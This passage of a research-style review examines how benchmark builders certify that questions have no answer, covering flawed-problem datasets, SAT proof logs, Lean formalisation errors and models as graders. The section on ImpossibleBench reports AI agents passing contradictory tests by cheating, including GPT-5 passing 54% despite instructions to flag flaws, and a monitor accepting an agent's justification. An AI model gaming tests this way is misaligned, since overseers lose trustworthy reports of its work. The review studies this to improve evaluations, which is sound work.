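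The experts rejected 23% of the problems with a deleted condition and 17% of those with a contradiction. That fits the ticket example, because the rest of a problem may supply a missing premise but can't resolve a real contradiction. The experts also rejected items for other reasons, such as a rewrite that deleted too much to leave a proper maths problem.

They also needed rules about what counts as an answer. Under the guidelines, if a deletion lets a quantity grow without limit, a question about its maximum still has an answer, infinity, unless the question asks for the largest real number.

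Xue and colleagues used the same procedure to make 5,085 unsolvable problems for training models, but skipped the human check because of the cost. They considered an 80% pass rate good enough for training. If the rate were the same for these problems, about 1,000 of them would have failed the check. Some of those would be solvable, and training on them would teach a model to give up on problems that have answers.

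#### RaCGEval: people decide the label

For RaCGEval, the label based on the edit was only provisional. Four programming experts separately labelled each item as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable, then discussed the items on which they disagreed. They were looking for cases such as a replacement function that also works. Two more experts then labelled the items without seeing the earlier labels.

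The three resulting sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. Given how common each label is in the dataset, this corresponds to the same verdict in roughly 84% of comparisons. There are only three function descriptions to read, so missed answers are probably not the main cause of the disagreements. The main cause may be the middle category, since people can differ about how much of a request a function fulfils, but the overall kappa doesn't show agreement for each category.

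### Checkers who already know the flaw

The experts who checked ReliableMath saw the original problem, its answer, the changed condition and a model's explanation of why the new problem was unsolvable. Under their guidelines, they did not have to solve the problem. This made the work faster, but they could repeat any mistake in the model's explanation.

How much this matters depends on the edit. An explanation of a contradiction can be a complete proof, which a checker can verify equally well whether they discover it or learn it from the builder. In the problem about $N$, for example, $N$ and $Q + R$ differ by $999Q$, which is 4,995 because $Q = 5$. Since 4,995 is not divisible by 7, the two numbers can't leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

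An explanation that a premise is missing is much weaker. Someone who reads "the number of tickets is missing, so there are two unknowns and only one equation" may well agree. Only a checker who tries to solve the £86 problem is likely to find the answer, four adults.

Xue and colleagues' figures for the four sources of their problems give some reason for concern.

| Source of the original problems | Rewritten problems | Rejected by the models | Rejected by people, out of the rest |
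| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 546 | 18% | 29% |
| AMC (a harder competition) | 482 | 22% | 22% |
| Minerva (college science) | 508 | 20% | 13% |
| AIME (the hardest competition) | 170 | 17% | 6% |

The models rejected similar shares of every problem set, but the experts rejected far fewer of the hardest competition problems. The rewrites of those problems may have been better, since a difficult problem may depend on all its conditions. Or the experts may have been more likely to overlook a surviving answer in a hard problem than in an easy one. Asking people to solve a sample of the accepted AIME problems without the explanation would help settle this.

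Peng and colleagues combined both kinds of check. They first had DeepSeek-R1 look for a contradiction without help. If it found none, they showed it the planned contradiction and had it judge the problem again. They kept a problem if the model judged it unsolvable on either attempt, and they checked the test set by hand.

Finding the flaw unaided is good evidence that it exists, but the second attempt gives a botched problem another chance to pass. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of botched problems without help and 40% of the rest when it sees the plan. The procedure would then accept 46% of all botched problems. But without the second attempt, the dataset would contain only contradictions that DeepSeek-R1 can find alone, and so would be too easy for similar models.

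UnsolvableQA also contains puzzles labelled by exhaustive programs. Gemini 3 recognised at least 90% of the unsolvable puzzles of every type, but only 21% of the unsolvable maths problems. The maths score could be low because Gemini 3 ignored contradictions in the problems and solved the originals, or because some of the labels are false, and the score doesn't show which.

For deletions, a builder could ask for better evidence than an explanation. The checker can replace the deleted value with a different one and solve the problem again. In the £95 problem, 13 tickets give one adult and 9 tickets give eight adults, which proves that the answer depends on the missing number. In the £86 problem, 11 tickets would give $4a = 9$, which has no whole-number solution. No other replacement works either, and a checker who kept trying would begin to suspect that the premise was never needed.

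Later projects that reuse a dataset inherit any errors left in its labels. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated ReliableMath's problems into French and Greek and used its labels as the ground truth. People checked that the translations preserved the mathematical content, the numbers and the type of problem. An accurate translation of a mislabelled problem would pass this check and keep the false label.

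### Edits that are easy to spot

An edit can succeed in removing the answer and still produce a poor test item. If it yields nonsense, a model can pass by noticing odd wording. Guo and colleagues used an older language model, GPT-2, to filter out such questions. It calculates how probable a sentence is, and they kept an edited question only if

$$-\log p(Q') + \log p(Q) \le 0.4$$

where $Q$ is the original and $Q'$ the edited version. With natural logarithms, the edited question has to be at least about two thirds as probable as the original. At least three workers then judged each question. The reason they chose most often for calling a question unanswerable was that it was unclear, so the filter had evidently let through many questions that people found confusing.

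Experts rated about 42% of the final ReliableMath problems as having an obvious flaw. Finding the flaw in the rest took step-by-step reasoning, sometimes for several minutes. A test made up of obviously flawed problems would mostly measure whether a model is willing to object, which is useful to know but is weak evidence that the model can recognise an impossible problem that looks normal.

Some traces of an edit are harder for people to see. Tran and colleagues trained one model on their swapped passages and another on SQuAD 2.0, then added typos to answerable questions. With four altered words per question, the F1 score of the model trained on swapped passages fell from 88.6 to 34.5, while the other model's fell from 86.1 to 56.8. Tran and colleagues don't settle the cause, but the first model may have learned to abstain whenever a word in the question is missing from the passage. That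 rule would often work on swapped passages, but it would also make the model abstain on answerable questions with typos, because the misspelled words are missing from the passage too.

Experts can write subtler flaws themselves. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, 64 mathematicians built SOOHAK, which has 340 problems at graduate and research level and 99 with deliberate flaws. This approach has the same trade-off as AGent. A flawed problem tests a model better when it closely resembles a sound one, but the resemblance also makes it harder for a reviewer to be sure that the problem has no valid answer.

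### Impossible tasks for agents

ImpossibleBench draws on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Each bug comes with the fix that the developers adopted. To check their altered tests, Zhong and colleagues ran them on the adopted fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. If the unchanged code passed, an agent could pass by doing nothing, and ImpossibleBench would count this as cheating.

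At least one of the two passed for 8.8% of the tasks with a single altered result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. Zhong and colleagues discarded these tasks, leaving 349 in each version. They did not run this check on their 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that lacks standard solutions.

The check is easy to run and objective, but it tries only two of the many programs an agent could write. When two tests require different results from the same function call, the contradiction shows that no program can pass both without cheating. If only one test's expected result is altered, it conflicts with the description only if the description specifies what the result should be. For example, if the description doesn't specify the wording of an error message and the altered test expects new wording, the developers' fix would fail, but an agent could satisfy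 both the description and the test without cheating.

One of the published examples is close to this. An agent has to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings in place of the old ones. The altered test expects the value under the old name to take priority when a user supplies both. Zhong and colleagues consider this a contradiction of the task, but a model monitoring for cheating accepted the agent's argument that old configurations should keep working. Their short description of the task doesn't mention users who supply both names, so whether the test contradicts the task depends on how one reads the description.

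Requests for ordinary software can be riskier because the builder may not know everything the software can do. OSWorld's request to customise the background in VS Code is an example. Removing a tool from a small simulated environment is safer because the builder can list every remaining tool.

Grading can also undermine an impossible task. When a customer asks for something that company policy forbids, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. In 2025, such an agent earned points on the impossible tasks in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that does nothing would also get the ideal score in ImpossibleBench, where a lower pass rate is better, but Zhong and colleagues also report each model's performance on the original tasks, which would expose such an agent.

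An agent that recognises an impossible task needs a way to report it. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, even though it was told to stop and explain any flawed test. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, its pass rate fell to 9%. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

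## Solvers and proof checkers as certifiers of non-existence

Solvers and proof checkers can sometimes establish that an edited question has no answer, whereas a person or language model checking it can usually report only that they found none. These tools need the question translated into a language with exact rules (a formalisation), and their certificates cover only the translated question.

### Counting every solution

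The simplest method is to test every candidate and count the ones that work. For example, three queens cannot be placed on a 3×3 chessboard so that none attacks another. Each row and column must hold one queen, which leaves six arrangements, and in all six at least two queens share a diagonal, so the count is zero.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to puzzles that a program generates, such as sudokus, queens on boards up to 12 squares wide and small SAT formulas. A constraint solver lists every solution, saving time by abandoning any partial arrangement that breaks a rule. A model gets credit for any solution on the list, so no valid answer is missing from the key. The benchmark excludes puzzles with no solutions, but someone who wanted no-answer items could keep only those.

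Their test still relies on non-existence claims. If the solver lists one solution, the answer key is correct only if there is no second one. Anyone can check a listed solution by hand, but a count of zero provides no solution to check, so the user has to trust that the solver did not skip a valid candidate.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that several solvers, including the popular z3, wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" to problems that have solutions. One problem asked for a set that contains 0, has all its elements among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements in its union with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 answered that no such set exists.

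### Proof logs for SAT solvers

To avoid relying on the solver, users can have it write a proof that a separate program checks. Many SAT solvers log their proofs in a format called DRAT, in which each line adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. The four-clause formula discussed earlier, with every combination of $x$, $y$ and their negations, has a proof of two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

Here 1 stands for $x$, and 0 marks the end of a line. The first line adds the clause "$x$". The second adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

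To check a line, the program assumes that the new clause is false and follows the forced consequences. If $x$ is false, the clause $x \lor y$ forces $y$ to be true, and then $x \lor \lnot y$ fails. So $x$ must be true and the first line is valid. The second line needs no further assumption. Since $x$ is true, $\lnot x \lor y$ forces $y$ to be true, and then $\lnot x \lor \lnot y$ fails.

A line that begins with "d" deletes a clause the solver no longer needs. Deletion is always safe in a proof of unsatisfiability, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

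Some proof lines add a clause that does not follow from the formula, which is valid if the addition cannot eliminate every solution. Suppose the new clause is $\lnot a$. For each clause that contains $a$, the checker confirms that if $a$ is true, something else in that clause must also be true. Any solution in which $a$ is true therefore remains a solution when $a$ is switched to false. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) notes that such steps make DRAT as powerful, up to a polynomial factor, as resolution with abbreviations, which has short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

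A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that justify each line, whereas a proof in the later LRAT format lists them. In the example, the line that adds $x$ would also list the clauses $x \lor y$ and $x \lor \lnot y$ in the order of use. Because an LRAT checker doesn't have to search, it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes a checker that was proved correct and that confirmed the 68,667 clauses of one log in under nine seconds. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now be faster than solving the problem.

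Checkers without a correctness proof can be as unreliable as solvers. Philipp found that a checker distributed with the widely used drat-trim accepted a proof's final line without any justification. It therefore "verified" that $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)$ is unsatisfiable, although setting $x_2$ to true satisfies it. The main drat-trim program read "-010" as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight. Two checkers that Philipp's AI agents wrote and formally verified rejected all of the about 3,200 bad proofs.

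### A kilobyte and 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825 or any longer range.

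| | Numbers up to 7,824 | Numbers up to 7,825 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | A valid colouring exists | No valid colouring exists |
| Triples to check | 9,465 | 9,472 |
| Evidence | One colouring, about 1 kilobyte | A DRAT proof, almost 200 terabytes |
| Time to check | About a second | About 16,000 processor hours |

A colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 needs one bit per number, or 978 bytes in total. The proof that no colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 is about 200 billion times as large, even though the two problems differ by only one number and seven triples.

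Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and had a solver refute each one. They also needed a proof that the cases cover every colouring. Solving took about 35,000 processor hours (two days on 800 cores), and checking took a little less than half as long. When they applied the same split to the numbers up to 7,824, only one of the million cases contained a valid colouring. Someone who had searched a random half of the cases would have had a 50% chance of finding nothing, even though an answer exists.

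The proof compresses to 14 terabytes. Instead of publishing it, Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte record of how they divided up the search. A reader can use this record to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it.

Part of the reason for the result is short. Colours are interchangeable, so suppose that 2,520 is red. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are then red, and 625 and 7,800 are blue. But

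$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2$$

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The equations are easy to check. The difficulty is in "every valid colouring", which is itself a claim that no exception exists. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof short enough for people to read.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification of the result, using a checker that was itself proved correct. Confirming that the million cases cover every possibility took 12 minutes, and confirming that each case is impossible took 2,608 days of processor time. The paper adds that the translation into a formula must also be correct. A 19-line program did that translation, short enough for a person to read.

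An error in those 19 lines could undermine the impossibility result only if the program had added a false triple, such as 3, 4 and 6. If it had left out some triples, the result would still be true, because adding the missing conditions could not create a valid colouring. Omissions would matter for the colouring up to 7,824, since it could satisfy an incomplete list of triples but break one that is missing.

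### Contradiction and non-existence in Lean

A SAT formula has finitely many assignments, but many mathematical questions range over infinitely many numbers. Proof assistants such as Lean can handle these questions. The user or an AI system writes a statement and a proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

Lean has a statement called `False`, which is provable only from contradictory assumptions. To certify that a problem is contradictory, one therefore derives `False` from its premises. Suppose a problem states that an integer $x$ satisfies both $x + 3 = 5$ and $2x = 6$:

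```lean
example (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x + 3 = 5) (h₂ : 2 * x = 6) : False := by
  omega
```

The first line names the two premises and states the goal. The `omega` command runs an integer arithmetic procedure that finds the contradiction and builds a proof for the kernel to check.

To certify that a problem has no solution, one proves the negation of the statement that a solution exists. This is the equation from the section on complexity theory, where one side is even and the other odd:

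```lean
example : ¬ ∃ x y : ℤ, 2 * x + 4 * y = 5 := by
  rintro ⟨x, y, h⟩
  omega
```

In Lean, "not $P$" means that $P$ implies `False`. The second line assumes a solution exists and calls its two numbers `x` and `y`, and the third line derives a contradiction. The symbol ℤ limits the claim to integers. If it were ℚ, the rational numbers, the statement would be false, since $x = 5/2$ and $y = 0$ is a solution.

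Lean can also check a proof that a problem lacks a needed premise. The proof gives two different answers that both fit the problem as stated, such as one adult and eight adults in the £95 ticket problem.

Showing that a question has no valid answer is usually harder than checking an answer, but in a theorem-proving test a single counterexample is enough. Each item asks for a proof, and a false statement has none. An early version of CombiBench, a test of combinatorics problems, asked for a proof that 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints. It did not require the points to be distinct, and if they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 releases of five Lean tests and found 79 counterexamples. The releases contain 10,318 problems, though some appear in more than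 one release.

### When the premises prove anything

The proof in the first Lean example would still work if `False` were replaced with `x = 100`. Contradictory premises imply every statement, because there is no case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Logicians call such a conclusion vacuously true. A kernel-checked answer therefore doesn't show that a problem has a valid answer, because the problem could be contradictory, and then every other answer would be provable too.

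Another early CombiBench item was about an infinite word whose shortest period is $N$. The formal version required that the word not repeat with any smaller period, but it counted 0 as a period. Every word repeats after zero steps, so the premises were contradictory and an automated prover could prove the statement without doing the combinatorics.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a subtler case, about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean translation included the false assumption that their real parts also increase. Every language-model judge in the study accepted the translation. Mei and Douglas caught the mistake with a mechanical test that replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary unknown statement. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the premises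 are contradictory.

How often this happens depends on how the formal statements were made. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 398 faults, each with a machine-checkable certificate. Half of them are in ProverBench, whose files state 199 problems as axioms, so a prover could cite the theorem as its own proof. FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 certified findings for 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% had a certified defect. These figures include counterexamples and other faults as well as contradictory premises.

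Contradictions were much more common in *Prove What You Can* (2026), which tests whether a hypothesis follows from premises written in English, with "true", "false" and "uncertain" as the possible labels. After a language model formalised the premises, a prover changed 378 labels. In 69 of these cases (18%), the formal premises were contradictory. The prover tried to prove the hypothesis before trying its negation, so it labelled all 69 "true". This was wrong in 41 cases and right by luck in 28. In 13 of the 41 wrong cases, the correct label was "uncertain", so the prover gave a definite answer to a question that had no definite answer.

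These errors also show how a proof of `False` can mislead. In 56 of the 69 cases, the original premises were already contradictory once translated. One cause was the phrase "either ... or", which the model translated as allowing both options when the test meant exactly one. Anyone using a proof of `False` to certify a question as ill-posed would have had a valid proof for each of these 56 questions, though the English premises were presumably consistent.

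Someone can show that a problem's premises are consistent by exhibiting one object that meets all of them and having Lean confirm it. This is easy for most school problems, but for the Fresnel zeros it would mean describing an infinite sequence. The mechanical test is easier to apply but gives false alarms. It flagged 12 of 617 statements from six research projects, and experts found real defects in four of those.

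### Whether the formal statement matches the question

A valid certificate can be for the wrong problem. In an example from Philipp, the solver Sundance ignored commands marking some assumptions as temporary. It combined assumptions that were not meant to hold at the same time and reported a contradiction. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was a valid refutation of those combined assumptions.

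Lean's conventions can change the meaning of a question. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. Division by zero and the square root of a negative number also give 0. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) includes a valid proof of a mistranslated olympiad problem that the subtraction rule had made easier.

These conventions cause particular problems for questions with no valid answer. A direct translation of "What is the square root of −1 over the real numbers?" has the provable answer 0. So does the cotangent of −540° if the translation divides the cosine by the sine. To express the intended claim, the translator has to state that no real number has a square of −1, which requires already understanding why the question has no answer.

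Translation errors are common in some collections. ProofNet is a set of 371 undergraduate problems, and an earlier audit that Mei and Douglas use labelled 204 of 367 formal statements incorrect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automatic checks on a version of ProofNet and obtained only five certified findings. Most translation errors leave a consistent, provable statement that differs from the original, and no mechanical check of the formal statement alone can detect the difference.

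Experts reviewed the research statements flagged by Mei and Douglas's checks and confirmed defects in 205 of the 617 checked (33%). In 21 of these, the fault was in the source, not the translation. The experts did not review the unflagged statements, which may contain more defects.

Errors can make a test look easier or harder. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes olympiad problems that became unprovable because a needed premise was missing. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) identifies at least three other problems in the same test whose formal version was weaker than the original or did not match it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements from four tests. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the correction, one solved three and the other solved two. Before the correction, failure on these items looked like a limitation of the provers.

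A related error affected Erdős problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version, which was weaker than the problem Paul Erdős had intended. The short proof revealed the mistake, which a failed search would not have done.

#### Who checks the translation

Language models can compare the two versions, but they miss many errors. Mei and Douglas measured how many of the statements each method accepted were in fact labelled incorrect:

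| Method | Special functions | Graduate problems | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

The combined checks translate the Lean statement back into English for comparison, test equations at sample numbers and look for vacuous proofs. They have lower error rates, but they also flagged 45% of the correct statements about special functions, which a person has to sort out.

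The numerical test can find errors already in the source. One graduate problem asked for a proof that a single constant $C$ bounds a certain error by $C|z|^{m+1}$ for every $m$. For the exponential function and $m = 1$, this would require $|z| \le C|z|^2$, which fails for small $z$ whatever $C$ is. The Lean translation was faithful and all the model judges accepted it, but the theorem was false, so the original request for a proof had no valid answer.

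Judging that a translation is faithful is like judging that a question has no answer, because a single counterexample can refute either claim but no single observation can confirm it. For this reason, *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks models to fix software and prove the fix correct, uses an adversarial audit in which a model tries to write a program that satisfies the formal specification but that anyone reading the original request would call wrong. The model succeeded for two of 2,997 specifications. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong, but a better attacker might succeed more often.

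A translation into Lean can produce a false no-answer label by adding a restriction, so this is the mismatch to look for. For example, writing "natural number" where the question allows any integer may remove the only solution. Dropping a condition doesn't cause this problem, because if Lean proves that the looser version has no solution, the original has none either.

### RePro: certified answers to rewritten problems

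Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, use Lean to build test items with verified answers. They rewrite problems from two mathematics tests, GSM8K (primary-school problems) and MATH (school competition problems), so that models cannot rely on memorised solutions. The process has several stages:

1. A language model rewrites the problem and rejects versions that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
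2. Another model translates the new problem into Lean. The translation must compile, and a judge model must find it consistent with the English version three times out of three.
3. A prover gets up to three attempts at a proof, which Lean checks.
4. A model copies the answer from the proof without doing any further calculation, then checks that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

Zhou and colleagues reject contradictory problems in the first stage, even if Lean could derive an answer. This is the right policy, because Lean could derive any answer from contradictory premises. But protection against vacuous truth then depends on a language model's judgement rather than a proof. Zhou and colleagues also state that the comparison in the second stage is not a formal proof that the two versions match.

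The pipeline retained 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems. On MATH, retention fell from 92% at the easiest level to 34% at the hardest. It retained none of 30 problems from AIME, a harder competition.

To validate the results, people checked 2,400 rewritten problems, 600 from RePro and 600 from each of three other rewriting methods. They saw the original problem, the new one and the proposed answer, but not the Lean code or the pipeline's verdict. They judged whether each problem was clear and solvable, and whether the answer was correct. Their judgements agreed with the pipeline's in every case.

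For RePro's own items, 600 checks without a fault suggest an error rate below about 0.5%, a large improvement on other methods, which had wrong answers for 5% to 20% of their items. Agreement on all 7,200 judgements is still surprising, because experts who checked edited questions in other studies disagreed on some of them. These problems may be easier to judge, and people had already helped with ambiguous cases in the evaluation that the human judges were asked to confirm.

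RePro certifies answers, but one of its formats would also work for no-answer items. One rewritten problem is to find all real numbers at which $g(x) = 5x - 12$ equals its inverse. The Lean theorem states that the set of solutions is exactly {3}, so proving it also rules out any other solution. If the function were $g(x) = x + 12$, its inverse would be $x - 12$, and a similar theorem could state that the set is empty.

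### Searching for a proof and a disproof

A prover that only looks for proofs cannot distinguish a false statement from a hard one. Some systems therefore also search for a disproof. *h1* (2026) instructs its prover to prove or disprove each statement and warns that "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is a fallacy. The prover may switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation, and Lean checks the result.

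The preferred way to disprove a theorem is to prove the negation of the whole statement, including its premises. Suppose the theorem is "for every $x$, if $x$ meets condition $H$, then $C$ holds". Its negation requires some $x$ that meets $H$ and for which $C$ fails. If a prover instead assumes $H$ and derives "not $C$", the proof may succeed only because $H$ is contradictory. In that case the theorem is vacuously true and cannot be disproved.

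*Vero* (2026) gives AI agents a similar option in a test of writing verified software. Normally an agent has to write a program and prove that it meets a list of specifications. It can instead submit a proof that no program meets one of them, or that each is achievable alone but some of them conflict. In symbols, the first claim is

$$\neg \exists\, p : S(p)$$

where $p$ ranges over programs and $S$ is the specification. An agent that recognises an impossible item can thus prove it, and the test's builders don't have to guess whether the agent gave up. They used such proofs to correct the test while they were developing it.

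If both searches fail, the item's status remains unknown. RePro's failure on 30 AIME problems shows why a failed proof search should not be treated as a no-answer label. The original problems all have answers, so the label would mostly have identified problems that were too hard for the prover.

### Claims that these tools cannot certify

The claim that no web page names a scientist's father can't be usefully formalised. A program can search a fixed collection for a particular string, but whether a passage answers the question depends on what its words mean. Solvers and proof checkers also can't handle vague and subjective questions, because writing one in Lean would mean choosing one reading and removing the vagueness. Zhou and colleagues similarly exclude text-based problems that depend heavily on the meaning of ordinary language.

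For an agent's task, a solver could prove that no sequence of actions succeeds in a model of the environment. This is feasible for a small simulation with a complete list of tools, but a desktop computer has far more possible actions. If the model omitted VS Code's extensions, the solver would correctly prove that nobody can customise the editor's background in the model, even though users could do it on the real computer.

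In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. It follows that, even for questions this exact, every reliable proof system leaves some equations without a certificate of non-existence. If a solution exists, a program that tries all the integers in turn will eventually find it. If every equation without a solution had a proof of non-existence in one reliable system, a second program could find it by searching through all the system's proofs, and running both programs would settle every equation. When an equation does have a solution, that solution serves as a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic.

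## Experiments on models as graders and as judges of answerability

Solvers and proof checkers cannot handle most questions in ordinary language, so many test builders use language models both to grade answers and to decide whether a question has a valid answer. Grading should be easier. The experiments so far are consistent with this expectation but do not quite test it, and they also show that models are often poor graders.

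### Grading proofs and programs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. A step counted as correct only if it was true, properly justified and independent of any earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, and four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct.

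The three models also marked their own solutions. For nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This is a low bar. Suppose a share $s$ of the steps is correct, and the model accepts a share $p$ of the correct steps and catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones. It then marks this share of the steps correctly:

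$$sp + (1-s)c$$

A model that accepts everything has $p = 1$ and $c = 0$, so it scores $s$. To score higher, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

The average of $p$ and $c$ is more informative, because a verifier that accepts everything scores 50% on it. GPT-5 was the best of 29 verifiers at 86.5%. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each accepted more than 97% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% and 44% of the wrong ones.

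These errors resemble those of annotators who search a page and miss the answer. One wrong step is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires checking every step. Similarly, one valid answer refutes a no-answer label, but confirming the label requires ruling out every possible answer. The proof grader has less to check, since a proof has only a few dozen steps.

Results are similar in university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote proofs for 272 problems. Forty-eight experts and seven judge models scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even the strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

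In one case, judges gave 0.5 and 0.9, the second a passing score, to the construction of a Venn diagram that a theorem rules out. A concrete construction should be among the easiest answers to check, but the grader has to examine the object as well as the argument for it.

More detailed marking instructions do not reliably improve grading. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 with a general marking scheme and 0.67 with a stricter one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human grader gave zero points. The small model Qwen3-8B gave it an average of 0.85 points with a simple template and 5.75 with a fuller one. The model's output with the simple template listed a disconnected graph as a flaw in the proof, while its output with the fuller one gave credit for showing that the graph was connected.

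Programs that grade code can also make the opposite error and reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, each of which three software engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4%. The tests required details of one particular solution in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for features missing from the task description in 18.8%.

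One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description does not mention that name, so a solution that works but uses a different name fails. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. But the 82 faulty tasks are at least 16% of the 500.

A test like this is fair only if every valid solution looks like the one its writer had in mind. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that would fail, which may be why the first three reviewers missed so many faulty tests. A test can also be unfair even if a model passes it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

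In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of problem, measuring how much more often a solver's answers were correct after a verifier had filtered them. Accuracy improved little when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Every problem had a solution, so the experiment did not directly test no-answer labels, but the results give some reason to doubt that a model can confirm its own "no answer" verdict by rechecking it.

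### Formulas with and without a solution

SAT formulas work well for testing judgements of answerability because a solver can determine the correct label. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, started with unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable with one small edit, such as deleting a clause. They made 70 pairs for each number of variables and counted a pair as correct only if the model classified both formulas correctly.

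Scoring by pairs reveals when a model always gives the same answer. A model that calls every formula satisfiable classifies half the formulas correctly but gets no pair right. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. On formulas with 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 20%, which is worse than random guessing, because they called nearly every formula satisfiable. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, though only about a fifth of its runs finished.

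Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, looked for the cause in the written reasoning of five older open models. They chose formulas of intermediate difficulty for each model. Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of the satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. This gap is more striking because the model had to supply a valid assignment for a satisfiable formula but needed only the right verdict, with or without a proof, for an unsatisfiable one.

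On unsatisfiable formulas, the models tended to propose assignments, check them and wrongly declare that one worked. Sourav and Balwani then told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases, follow forced consequences and look for contradictions, and its accuracy on a set of unsatisfiable formulas rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. The model evidently had much of the necessary skill but had been using a method suited to finding solutions. The new prompt could also make it call more satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable, so a fair test of the prompt needs both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

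Neither experiment compares grading with judging answerability. On the satisfiable formulas, the models had to find a solution, which is harder than checking one. No published study appears to have tested both abilities on the same items. SAT formulas would make this easy, because a model could check a proposed assignment, decide whether any valid assignment exists, and check a short resolution refutation, all for formulas of the same size. The last task would separate the difficulty of finding a proof that no valid assignment exists from the difficulty of checking one.

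### Multiple-choice questions without the right option

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and half of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a test from African medical schools. The models could decline to choose if no option was appropriate. A second, more cautious prompt told them to abstain unless they were highly confident. The table shows how often each model still chose an option when the correct one had been removed.

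| Model | MedQA | MedQA, cautious prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
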